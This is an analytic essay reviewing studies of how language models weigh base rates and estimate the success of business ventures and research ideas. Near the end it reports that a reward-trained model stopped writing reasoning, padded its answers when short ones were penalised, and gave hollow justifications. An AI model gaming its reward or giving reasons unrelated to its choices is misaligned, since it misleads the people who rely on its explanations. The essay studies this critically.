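Huang and colleagues list base-rate neglect among the biases they cover, but none of the 30 tests they reused was designed to measure it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question labeled base-rate neglect. It describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model that knows this rule can answer correctly, and the question contains no base rate to neglect.

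Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use base rates by changing the base rate while keeping the evidence fixed. They told six models about 100 professors, of whom either 25 or 75 taught computer science and the rest taught humanities. The models read a description of one professor, Jason, drawn at random, and estimated the chance that he taught computer science. Going from 25 to 75 computer scientists raises the starting odds from 1:3 to 3:1, so the odds that Jason teaches computer science should rise ninefold, whatever his description.

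When the description gave no hint of Jason's field, four of the six models did almost exactly this, answering 25% and then 75%. When it made him sound like a typical computer scientist, the base rate had little effect on the answers. GPT-4o answered 74% when the group had 25 computer scientists and 78% when it had 75. If its first answer was right, its second should have been 96%. The six models raised the odds by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6, when they should have raised them ninefold. They did even worse when Jason sounded like a humanities professor.

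These models could use a base rate but mostly stopped using it when given a vivid description, and a user who asks about a plan nearly always supplies one. When Li and Rui replaced "indicate" with "compute" in the request for a probability, the models worked through the calculation and largely stopped neglecting the base rate.

In another experiment, the models had to supply the base rates themselves, which makes it the closest of these tests to a real appraisal. They read a description of a graduate student called Adam and estimated how likely he was to study agricultural and veterinary science, business or computer science. The models estimated that business had four to ten times as many students as agricultural and veterinary science. But the description of Adam resembled a student of agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest field, and the models' answers followed that resemblance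 rather than the size of the fields.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a description can be strong enough evidence to outweigh a low base rate. Li and Rui argue that this one wasn't, but they rely on the models' own ratings of how common such a description would be in each field. The models' poor recall of base rates is stronger evidence of a mistake. GPT-4o put agricultural and veterinary science at 2% to 4% of graduate students when asked directly, but used values between 10% and 30% when working out Adam's chances. Like Seymour Fox with his curriculum teams, it had a reasonable figure but did not use it in its forecast.

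Results from newer models are more mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test in which models learned what share of a set of texts was written by AI, then judged whether a given text was. It compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants. In five of six model families, the base models gave the stated share too little weight and the post-trained ones gave it too much. The size of the change between the two versions depended on the model and the wording, and the paper treats its standard for the right weight as a reference point rather than a rule that every sensible judge must follow.

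*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes two models that used base rates fairly accurately in a question about doctors and nurses, but then rated a person who reasoned the same way as unfair, inaccurate and unintelligent. Job stereotypes are a sensitive subject, so a model might not object to someone who cites the failure rate of cafés. Still, the result shows that a model's own use of a base rate is a poor guide to how it will judge a person who uses one.

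Some newer models give stated base rates too much weight. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) therefore seems to oversimplify when it treats neglect of base rates as a well-established trait that persists across model generations. Findings on anchoring, a related bias, are also mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites studies that found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason at length, and another that found it persisted in stronger GPT models.

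All these tests of base rates except the question about Adam give the rate in the prompt, but someone who asks a chatbot about opening a café will rarely include it.

### How OptimismBench works

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tests how models estimate a plan's chances when the prompt has no base rate. It uses 60 short invented scenarios, ten each about business, projects at work, public policy, academic life, health habits and everyday matters. In one, a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to start selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the chance that the online store becomes profitable and, separately, the chance that it does not.

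The researchers put these questions to 16 models from eight companies, five to ten times each. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have all since released newer ones.

As a check, Cho and Koshiyama added 15 questions that do state a probability or allow the model to calculate one. Some concern dice, coins and cards, and others give a base rate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants or a venture capital firm that invests in 10% of the start-ups it sees. Every model reproduced these figures exactly. But the instructions told the models to use any statistics in the scenario, and the scenarios contained little else to weigh against them. Li and Rui's older models also did well under those conditions, but failed when they had to weigh a description of Jason against the base rate.

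The 60 main scenarios can't show whether a model would supply a base rate of its own, because the instructions restrict it to the information in the scenario and include the line "Do not introduce external assumptions." Starting from the usual success rate of small online stores would break this rule, so a model that leaves out such a figure may simply be following the instructions.

### What moves an estimate

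Cho and Koshiyama found that adding a single favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario had a large effect on the models' answers. For a start-up that might run out of money, the favourable sentence was about customers who had renewed several times, and the unfavourable one was about expenses growing almost as fast as revenue. The gap between answers to the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

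Loyal customers and rising expenses are evidence, though, so an appraiser should respond to them. If the answers were centred on 50%, a gap of 20.5 points means the favourable version had about 2.3 times the odds of the unfavourable one. For a gap of 25.8 points the factor is about 2.9, close to the weight of the signed contract in the earlier example. Whether that is too much depends on how much more common such facts are among start-ups that survive, which can't be measured with invented start-ups.

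The same evidence should move an estimate by far fewer percentage points when success is rare. With a base rate of about 10%, a factor of 2.3 in the odds separates an estimate of 7% from one of 14%. A model that moved by 20 points would be reacting to the story as if the base rate were 50%. Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios in which a reasonable estimate could lie anywhere from 20% to 80%, so their results don't show how models handle evidence about plans that rarely succeed.

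They also checked whether estimates rise or fall steadily as evidence accumulates over several steps. In English, the estimates of five models moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Some of these reversals may be noise, because a model's answers vary a little when the same question is repeated. The models did much better on questions like the one about Linda, with error rates of 0% to 10%, so a model can evidently know a rule of probability and still weigh accumulating evidence inconsistently.

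A warning to GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and should correct for it lowered its mean estimate modestly, from 49.5 to 46.0. Because the cases were invented, there are no outcomes to show whether the lower estimate was more accurate. Like a premortem, the warning gave the model no information about how often such plans succeed.

Making the scenario about "you" or a close friend instead of a stranger barely changed the scores of the two models tested, which moved by less than two points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that sycophancy does not explain their results. This is a weak test of that conclusion, because no version has a user who has put their savings into the plan and hopes to hear that it will work.

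### Does the score measure optimism?

The best-known finding of OptimismBench is that 14 of the 16 models are optimistic. Scores for these 14 range from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Only Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7, count as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama calculate the score from a model's two answers, in percent:

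score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Removing the brackets gives P(success) + P(failure) − 100. The score is positive whenever the two answers add up to more than 100, and raising either answer raises it. A model that gives a plan a 30% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure scores +20, which counts as optimistic. The paper opens with a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that model hopeful, but it scores −15, which counts as pessimistic.

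The score can fail to detect real optimism. If a model gives every start-up a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure in a field where 10% succeed, it is far too optimistic, but it scores 0 because its answers add up to 100%.

Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of the warning with the score has the same problem. They say that the fall of about 3.6 points in GPT-5.4's mean estimate removed only about a third of its score of +10. But a warning that lowered the success estimate by five points and raised the failure estimate by five would make the model less optimistic without changing its score.

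An appendix gives the average answer to each question for six of the models. The last column of the table below shows the mean of each model's estimate of success and 100 minus its estimate of failure.

| Model | Score | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +13.1 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 47 |
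| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.0 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.8 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 47 |

Five of these models count as optimistic, but three of them (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated failure more likely than success. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards failure more than any other model in the table, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is classed as pessimistic. The combined figures all lie between 46% and 51%, so the six models hardly differ in overall optimism. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4 mini's score as "joint inflation" of both answers rather than a lean towards good outcomes, but still count it among the 14.

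The scenarios have no outcomes, so figures near 50% don't show that the models are balanced. The models are about right if half of such plans succeed in real life, but all of them are far too optimistic if only a tenth do.

GPT-5.4 mini gives plans an average 57% chance of success when asked how likely they are to succeed, but its answers imply a 44% chance of success when it is asked how likely they are to fail. A user could therefore get a noticeably different appraisal depending on which question they ask. One possible explanation is that the model's answers are biased towards whichever outcome the question mentions.

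GPT-5.4 mini gave success an average probability 14 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. GPT-5.4 mini also gave failure a higher probability, which a test that asked only about success would not show.

Each model is also fairly consistent in whether its answers add up to too much or too little. The scores kept the same sign when Cho and Koshiyama reworded the instructions or changed the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. In a comparison of 17 models across six languages, scores differed far more between models than between languages. The choice of model accounted for about 35% of the variation, while the scenario's subject area, such as business or policy, accounted for only about 4%.

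### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their post-trained chat versions. Both models in a pair have the same design and initial training, so post-training is the likely cause of any difference in their scores.

| Model | Score before post-training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
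| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance, and the criticism of the score doesn't undermine it if it is described as a change in the sum of the two answers. Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation, that post-training made the Llama models more hopeful about plans, can't be established without the separate answers.

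Post-training also did not reliably make the models more consistent. It moved five of the 11 models closer to 0, the score of a consistent model, and six further away. Qwen3 4B was almost perfectly consistent as a base model, but after post-training its answers added up to about 85.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Qwen's makers put more emphasis on rewarding truthfulness and Llama's on rewarding helpfulness, but they haven't tested this hypothesis. Some of the comparisons are also unreliable, because the two larger Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model about 11% of the time. Most of the models tested are also far smaller than the ones people use as chatbots.

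### Recommendations, opportunities and risks

In a smaller experiment with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama replaced the probabilities with other ratings. In one version, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend going ahead and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six models had negative scores, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large scored +5.5. When the models instead rated how significant a plan's opportunities and risks were, all seven had positive scores, from about +16 to +42.

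These signs conflict, and most models' recommendation and probability scores also have opposite signs. GPT-5.4, for example, scored +10.0 on probabilities, −37.4 on recommendations and +21.1 on opportunities and risks. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models recommend actions cautiously but emphasize the upside when they list what matters.

The scores don't establish either half of that, because they again depend only on the sum of two ratings. A model that rates both going ahead and the alternative at 30 scores −40, although it has no preference between them and may dislike both. In one scenario, a council can approve a bike-lane proposal as written or set it aside for further study. A sensible adviser might reject both options and suggest approving the lanes with changes.

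There isn't even a reason for the ratings of opportunities and risks to add up to 100, since a plan can have both large opportunities and large risks. A model that rates both at 70 scores +40, which counts as attention to the upside, but it would get the same score if it rated the opportunities at 50 and the risks at 90.

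## Model predictions about business ventures, checked against outcomes

Researchers can check whether a model expects too many ventures to succeed by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, but few have done so. Most studies of start-ups ask models for a yes-or-no answer, a ranking or a score out of 100, because investors mainly want to know which companies to look at first. Researchers have to do some arithmetic to learn anything about base rates from these answers.

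### Founders judged by their careers

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models short profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018, and asked them to predict whether each founder would succeed. The profiles cover education, jobs and any earlier companies sold or listed on a stock exchange, using only information from before the new company began. A founder counts as successful if the new company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million.

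By this definition, 810 of the founders (9%) succeeded. The success rate in the real population is 1.9%, but Chen and colleagues included extra successes to make the scores more stable.

A model might recognise a well-known founder and recall the outcome instead of predicting it, so Chen and colleagues removed names, employers, places and dates, and replaced each university with its world ranking. They then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. DeepSeek-R1, working offline, identified 17.2% from the original profiles but only 1.3% from the final ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the figure fell from 77% to 15%. Removing these details probably affected the predictions a good deal. OpenAI's o3 found 20.6% of the successes when the profiles hid little more than the founder's name, compared with 7.0% in the final version, although the fuller profiles also gave it more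 information to use.

Chen and colleagues report each model's precision, the share of its "success" answers that were right, and its recall, the share of the real successes that it found. Together these show how often a model answered "success":

share of "success" answers = recall × 9% ÷ precision

For GPT-4o, this is 16.2% × 9% ÷ 29.1%, or 5%. The last column below shows the lowest mean forecast that would fit each model's answers, assuming the model answers "success" only when it estimates the chance of success at 50% or more.

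| Model | Precision | Recall | "Success" answers | Lowest mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
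| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

### How much a "success" answer reveals

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "success" for about half of the founders. If each "success" meant a probability of at least 50%, its mean forecast was at least about 25% even if it gave the other founders no chance, which was far too optimistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also too optimistic, but less so.

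The low rates of "success" answers prove much less. A model that gave every founder a 40% chance would be far too optimistic, yet it would never answer "success". GPT-5's mean forecast could therefore have been anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. The low rates don't prove pessimism either. A well-calibrated forecaster would also rarely answer "success", because few founders have careers impressive enough to raise their chance of success from 9% to above 50%.

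Precision provides a second check, because a well-calibrated model that answers "success" only when it puts the chance at 50% or more should be right at least half the time it gives that answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 pass, though they picked only about 64 and 42 founders. The other seven models fail, including o3 and GPT-4o, which looked cautious by the first measure. Those two predicted success for few founders, but if they used the 50% threshold, they were overconfident about the ones they picked.

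All of this depends on how likely success had to be before a model predicted it. If the aim was to pick founders worth backing, a model might reasonably answer "success" at a 20% chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's lowest possible mean would then be about 10%, close to the true rate. Chen and colleagues don't print the prompt they used for predictions, so it is unclear whether the models were given the base rate, or even told that success meant $500 million and not just staying in business.

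The profiles may also encourage optimism. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) points out that the written version leaves out empty fields, so a model reads about a founder's past exits but isn't told when a founder has never sold a company or taken one public.

A model with a good outside view could do badly on this test. If it started from the real rate at which such start-ups get this far, 1.9%, it would underestimate the test group's rate of 9%. GPT-5's "success" answers were right 54% of the time in the test, but at the real rate they would be right about 18% of the time, assuming that the failed founders in the test are typical.

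Chen and colleagues report that most of the models beat leading venture capital firms, whose picks succeed 5.6% of the time, or 2.9 times the market rate. GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the success rate in the test. But investors can back only the companies that approach them and accept their money, while the models could choose from the whole list.

Newer results don't settle whether models are too optimistic. Language models still led the public VCBench leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026), but the leaderboard's single score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on precision, doesn't show how often a model predicts success. Among the original nine models, o3 scored 20.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.1%, even though Gemini predicted success about 20 times as often.

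Developers of specialised systems also choose the threshold for predicting success themselves. *LLM-AR* (2025) tunes its thresholds to maximise a score that favours precision even more strongly. In Kumar, Yin and colleagues' *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025), a language model turns founders' histories into data, and a trained statistical model predicts success only when the estimated chance exceeds 80%. How often such a system predicts success depends on its developers' goals and is little evidence of what a language model would predict by itself.

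### Ranking live Kickstarter projects

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used ventures whose outcomes had not happened yet, so the models could not have recalled them. In autumn 2025 they chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page to about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the funding goal and the money raised so far.

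Nineteen models then compared every project with every other, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. That made 870 comparisons per model, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three per person, and their answers produced one combined ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

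Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.74 between its ranking and the real one. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers. With only 30 projects, its lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects with models only. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was 0.63, and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting reached 0.69.

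This is good evidence that models can distinguish stronger ventures from weaker ones, but ranking tests don't measure average bias. According to the published list of projects, 11 of the 30 reached their funding goal. A model that predicted 30 successes could have scored as well as one that predicted 11.

However, the test mixed different classes of venture, so knowing their base rates would have helped. Of the 30 projects, 17 were apps, websites or other software, and only two of those reached their goal, compared with nine of the 13 physical products. In the 221 pairs that had one of each, the physical product raised more 87% of the time. A rule that always picked the physical product in those pairs, and guessed at random when both projects were of the same type, would get about 69% of all pairs right, slightly more than the best investor.

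Although this rule was chosen after seeing the earlier results, it also works on the 26 later projects, where it orders 83% of the mixed pairs and about 67% of all pairs correctly. Knowing how apps and gadgets usually do on Kickstarter would have been enough to match the best investor in the first round. Reaching Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% would also have required ordering about 71% of the same-type pairs correctly, which takes some judgement about the individual projects.

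The results don't show whether the models used the record of similar projects. The prompt listed six things to consider, including market size, the team's expertise and the project's appeal to backers, but not how similar projects had done. The models had to write an analysis of about 300 words before each answer, more than 16,000 in all. Searching these analyses for remarks about how apps usually fare would show how often a model mentions a reference class without being asked to.

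### Scores out of 100

Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on pitch decks that companies had sent to a British early-stage fund. The model rated six aspects of each company from 0 to 100, including its founders, market and sales so far, and software combined the ratings into one score. The main test used 142 companies that the fund had backed at least three years earlier. By July 2026, the fund had written off 43 of them, and 22 were worth more than twice what it had invested.

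The model scored the surviving investment higher than the write-off in 68% of pairs, so its scores were somewhat informative. But the write-offs averaged 67.5 out of 100, compared with 79.8 for the companies that had more than doubled. Most of the write-offs scored above 60, which an investor could have read as encouragement.

These scores aren't probabilities, so 67.5 doesn't mean the model gave a failing company a 67.5% chance. The instructions also told it to judge each company against what is normal at its stage, and all 142 had already passed the fund's own selection. A high score may have been fair by that standard, but the scores aren't linked to the fund's record, in which three in ten of these investments lost everything.

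The model may also have benefited from hindsight. Its web searches had no date limit, its company register data were current, and its training data ran to May 2026. For companies that more than doubled, it found outside support for 64% of the factual categories it checked, compared with only 38% for write-offs. Hindsight could have made its ranking look better than it would on new applications, which makes its high scores for failed companies more surprising.

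For comparison, Tang and Carson fitted a simple statistical model to each company's sector, stage and first investment from the fund. This is close to a crude reference class forecast, since it uses no information about the company's product or founders. It ordered 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-6 Luna, a difference well within the margin of error.

Tang and Carson also had the model review its own ratings and lower any that it could show were implausible. The review lowered ratings by an average of 4.2 points for the write-offs but only 1.2 for the companies that more than doubled. A blanket warning about optimism would lower the ratings of good and bad plans alike. Hindsight could explain part of the gap between the two averages too.

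### Weighing arguments for and against

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 mini to argue for and against investing in a start-up. The system gathers facts about the start-up, writes arguments on both sides, then criticises, rewrites and grades them on 14 criteria, including credibility and emotional appeal. The final version keeps the four best arguments on each side. It recommends investing if the total grade of the arguments in favour, adjusted by a margin the investor chooses, exceeds the total for those against.

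This design leaves out the base rate. If a quarter of similar companies succeed, a company with equally strong evidence for and against it has a 25% chance of success, but a system that only compares arguments treats the case as evenly balanced. The investor's margin has to correct for this, and the system gives no indication of how large that margin should be. Bae and colleagues print all their prompts, and none includes a question about how often similar start-ups succeed. The system starts from four questions about the company's fit with the investor, its team, its product and its market.

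Bae and colleagues tested the system on European start-ups that five venture capital funds had been watching in 2021. Of the 259 companies, about 25% succeeded, meaning that by September 2025 they had raised a Series A (usually the first large round of venture capital after seed funding) or a later round. Bae and colleagues tuned the system on half of the companies and tested it on the other half. They scored its ranking by the average precision at different cut-offs. The system scored 0.24, while a random order would score about 0.25.

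The model ranked new companies no better than chance. Bae and colleagues say that it matched the precision of the human investors, but those investors had backed only six of the 259 companies, two of which succeeded. Because the model's ranking was so uninformative, the best forecast for any of the companies would have been the base rate of 25%.

### Asking for probabilities

Average bias is easy to measure when models give probabilities, though it may not show up in every score. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) evaluates forecasts of whether announced mergers will go through (about 84% do). It splits the Brier score into calibration and discrimination.

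It also reports a version of the Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal total weight. This version can give a better score to a forecaster who ignores the base rate. Someone who gives every deal the base-rate 84% chance of completing has an ordinary Brier score of 0.13, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. With equal weights, the first forecaster's score worsens to 0.37 while the second's stays at 0.25.

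*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) asked three of Google's Gemini models to estimate the probability that a start-up would raise a Series A within 18 months. The start-ups had launched products on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. The models saw 11 facts about each launch, such as its category, votes and number of makers, but not the product's name or description. The prompt also stated the base rate, 0.78%.

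All three models' average predictions were close to the actual success rate. Across 6,753 launches, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a mean probability of success of 1.3%, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave 0.5%. For events this rare, ratios matter more than differences in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions implied about 1.7 times as many successes as there were, and the newer models' predictions implied about two-thirds as many.

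Most launches attract little attention, so it is reasonable to lower the estimate for an unpromising one. A well-calibrated forecaster also raises the estimate for promising launches by enough to keep the average at the base rate. The two newer models didn't raise theirs enough. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that Google may have overcorrected an earlier tendency towards overconfidence, but they did not test this. The study's records also miss some funded companies, so the true success rate was probably higher than the recorded one, which would make the newer models' underestimate larger and Gemini 2.5 Flash's overestimate smaller.

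The language models were less good at ranking the launches. They placed a funded company above an unfunded one in 70% to 73% of pairs, while a simple statistical model did so in 82.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the statistical model was trained on thousands of past outcomes and had more facts about each launch.

The stated base rate of 0.78% was too broad in that it combined years and product categories with different success rates. Of the launches in 2020, 1.29% led to a Series A in time, but only 0.50% of those in 2022 did, after venture funding had fallen sharply. Launches of payments products succeeded about three times as often as the average. The models saw each launch's date and category, so they could have started from a narrower reference class if they knew this history. But Ihlamur and colleagues gave the 0.78% figure in every prompt. Repeating the test on the same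 launches without that figure would show whether the models could have supplied a base rate themselves.

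## Model predictions about research and technical work, checked against results

Research papers record thousands of plans and their results, so a researcher can hide the results and ask a model to predict them. Most such studies give a model two ideas and ask which worked better. Because every pair has a winner, these tests measure how well a model ranks ideas. Like the Kickstarter test, they can't show whether it expects too many ideas to succeed. A few studies come closer to measuring optimism by asking models to predict the result of a single experiment or their own chance of completing a task.

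### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from AI conference papers. Each question gives a research goal and describes two methods of reaching it, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The model must predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) in the paper. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended on June 1, 2024, so that data should not include the result.

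Wen and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. Both this copy and the original could search for related papers from before the cut-off, much as a planner might look up similar projects. The trained copy picked the winner in 77% of the pairs and the original in about 52%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which were not trained on these outcomes either, did about as well as the original GPT-4.1 or slightly better.

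Searching past papers improved the model's predictions only when it got summaries of whole papers. On 600 of the pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the search tool, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with full summaries. The drop with abstracts could be noise. The abstracts also made the model favour older ideas.

Twenty-five researchers who work on language models also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The trained system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), while the researchers' majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raises the human score to 27. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could be luck, so its 77% accuracy on the full set is much stronger evidence of skill.

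The researchers hardly agreed with each other either. Each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time on average, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would each side with the majority 69% of the time on average. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and might have done better with more time. Unlike the trained system, they also often fell for mathematically complex methods that turned out not to work.

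### How a model can score below chance

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the question. Wen and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted a pair as right only if both answers were right. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first idea scores 0%. A model that guesses once and picks the same idea in both orders scores 50%.

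A model was scored correct only if it chose the right idea in both orders, which makes it hard to tell how good untrained GPT-4.1 was. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but that is fair only if the models nearly always chose the same idea in both orders. If GPT-4.1 did so for 80% of the pairs, it was right on 65% of those, a modest but real skill. The researchers answered each question once, so the rule made the test harder for the trained system than for the researchers.

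Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same rule on a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their results on each benchmark. Most of the pairs were for training, and 869 were for testing.

| Model | Test | Score before training | Score after |
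|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wen and colleagues | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Wen and colleagues | 51.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mule and colleagues | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Mule and colleagues | 20.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mule and colleagues | 40.7% | not trained |
| GPT-5 | Mule and colleagues | 61.1% | not trained |

Untrained Qwen3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, scored 2.7% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The most likely reason is that it often picked the same position regardless of which idea was there. A model that guessed at random would almost never score that low, but one that kept choosing the first idea easily could. When Mule and colleagues let Qwen3 8B reason before answering, it scored 25.3% on their own test.

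The paper's summary compares the scores of two different small models. The 30% it reports before training is Llama's score, and the 77.1% after training is Qwen's. Qwen scored 20.13% before training, according to the introduction, so training raised its score by 57 points. Llama's score rose by only 26.

GPT-5's 61.1% shows some skill, because even a consistent guesser would average 50%. But its training text may have included many of the results, since the test includes older papers. GPT-5 also did no better on pairs where one idea won by a wide margin (56%) than on close ones (62%). The trained Qwen model scored 85% on the widest gaps and 71% on the closest, as expected of a model that can distinguish strong ideas from weak ones.

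### What training on past results teaches

Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs, but both sets drew on the same benchmarks and years. Qwen could therefore have learned which types of method tend to do well on a particular benchmark. That would be a kind of outside view, even if the model never stated a base rate.

The trained model's results in other fields fit this explanation. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, its score dropped 31 points to 45.7%, while GPT-5's dropped 15 points to 46.0%. Part of the trained model's drop comes from harder questions, since this set includes pairs with very small differences and GPT-5's score also fell.

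Some of what Qwen3 learned carried over to Wen and colleagues' pairs. A version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on them, compared with 51.4% for untrained GPT-4.1 with search. However, Qwen3 is newer than GPT-4.1, so its training text may include some of the papers that contain the answers.

Models that predicted well did not always give good reasons. Mule and colleagues rewarded one version of Qwen for correct answers and for using the right format. It reached 72.7% accuracy, but partway through training it stopped writing any reasoning. When they penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. Another version scored 71.4% and often justified its choices superficially, for example by calling an idea more recent when neither description had a date. Only the versions trained first on examples of reasoning, and then with one particular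 method, gave coherent explanations throughout. A model's stated reason for preferring a plan can therefore be a poor guide to what produced the preference, even when the preference is right.

Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in a different way, by having a language model propose features that their system might be relying on, such as how specialised an idea is. They kept 289 of these features. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relied somewhat on such features, or on something correlated with them, but it still did well when they were misleading.

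Published papers are also an unusual sample of research. Researchers rarely publish a method that loses to everything they compare it with, so a new method in a paper is much more likely to beat the alternatives than a new idea that hasn't been tested. Wen and colleagues' system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea won, which rules out a simple preference for novelty. But a model that learned from papers how often new ideas succeed would still learn too high a base rate.

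Their last test avoids this problem. It uses 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from people and half from an AI system. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and the trained system had to predict whether it would beat an existing method. The system was right on 21 of the 33. The task is close to what a research team wants to know, but the paper doesn't give the number of ideas that beat the existing method. If only 12 did, predicting that every idea would fail would also have been right 21 times.

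### Ratings before and after the work

Mule and colleagues note that ideas from language models often bring no improvement when researchers try them, and cite *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) among their evidence. In that study, researchers carried out ideas from either experts or a language model, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where each idea came from. The model's ideas had scored higher as proposals, but their scores fell more than those of the experts' ideas, which erased the lead. Because the reviewers were people, the study doesn't show how highly a model would rate the same proposals, but a model appraising a proposal also has only the written version to go on.

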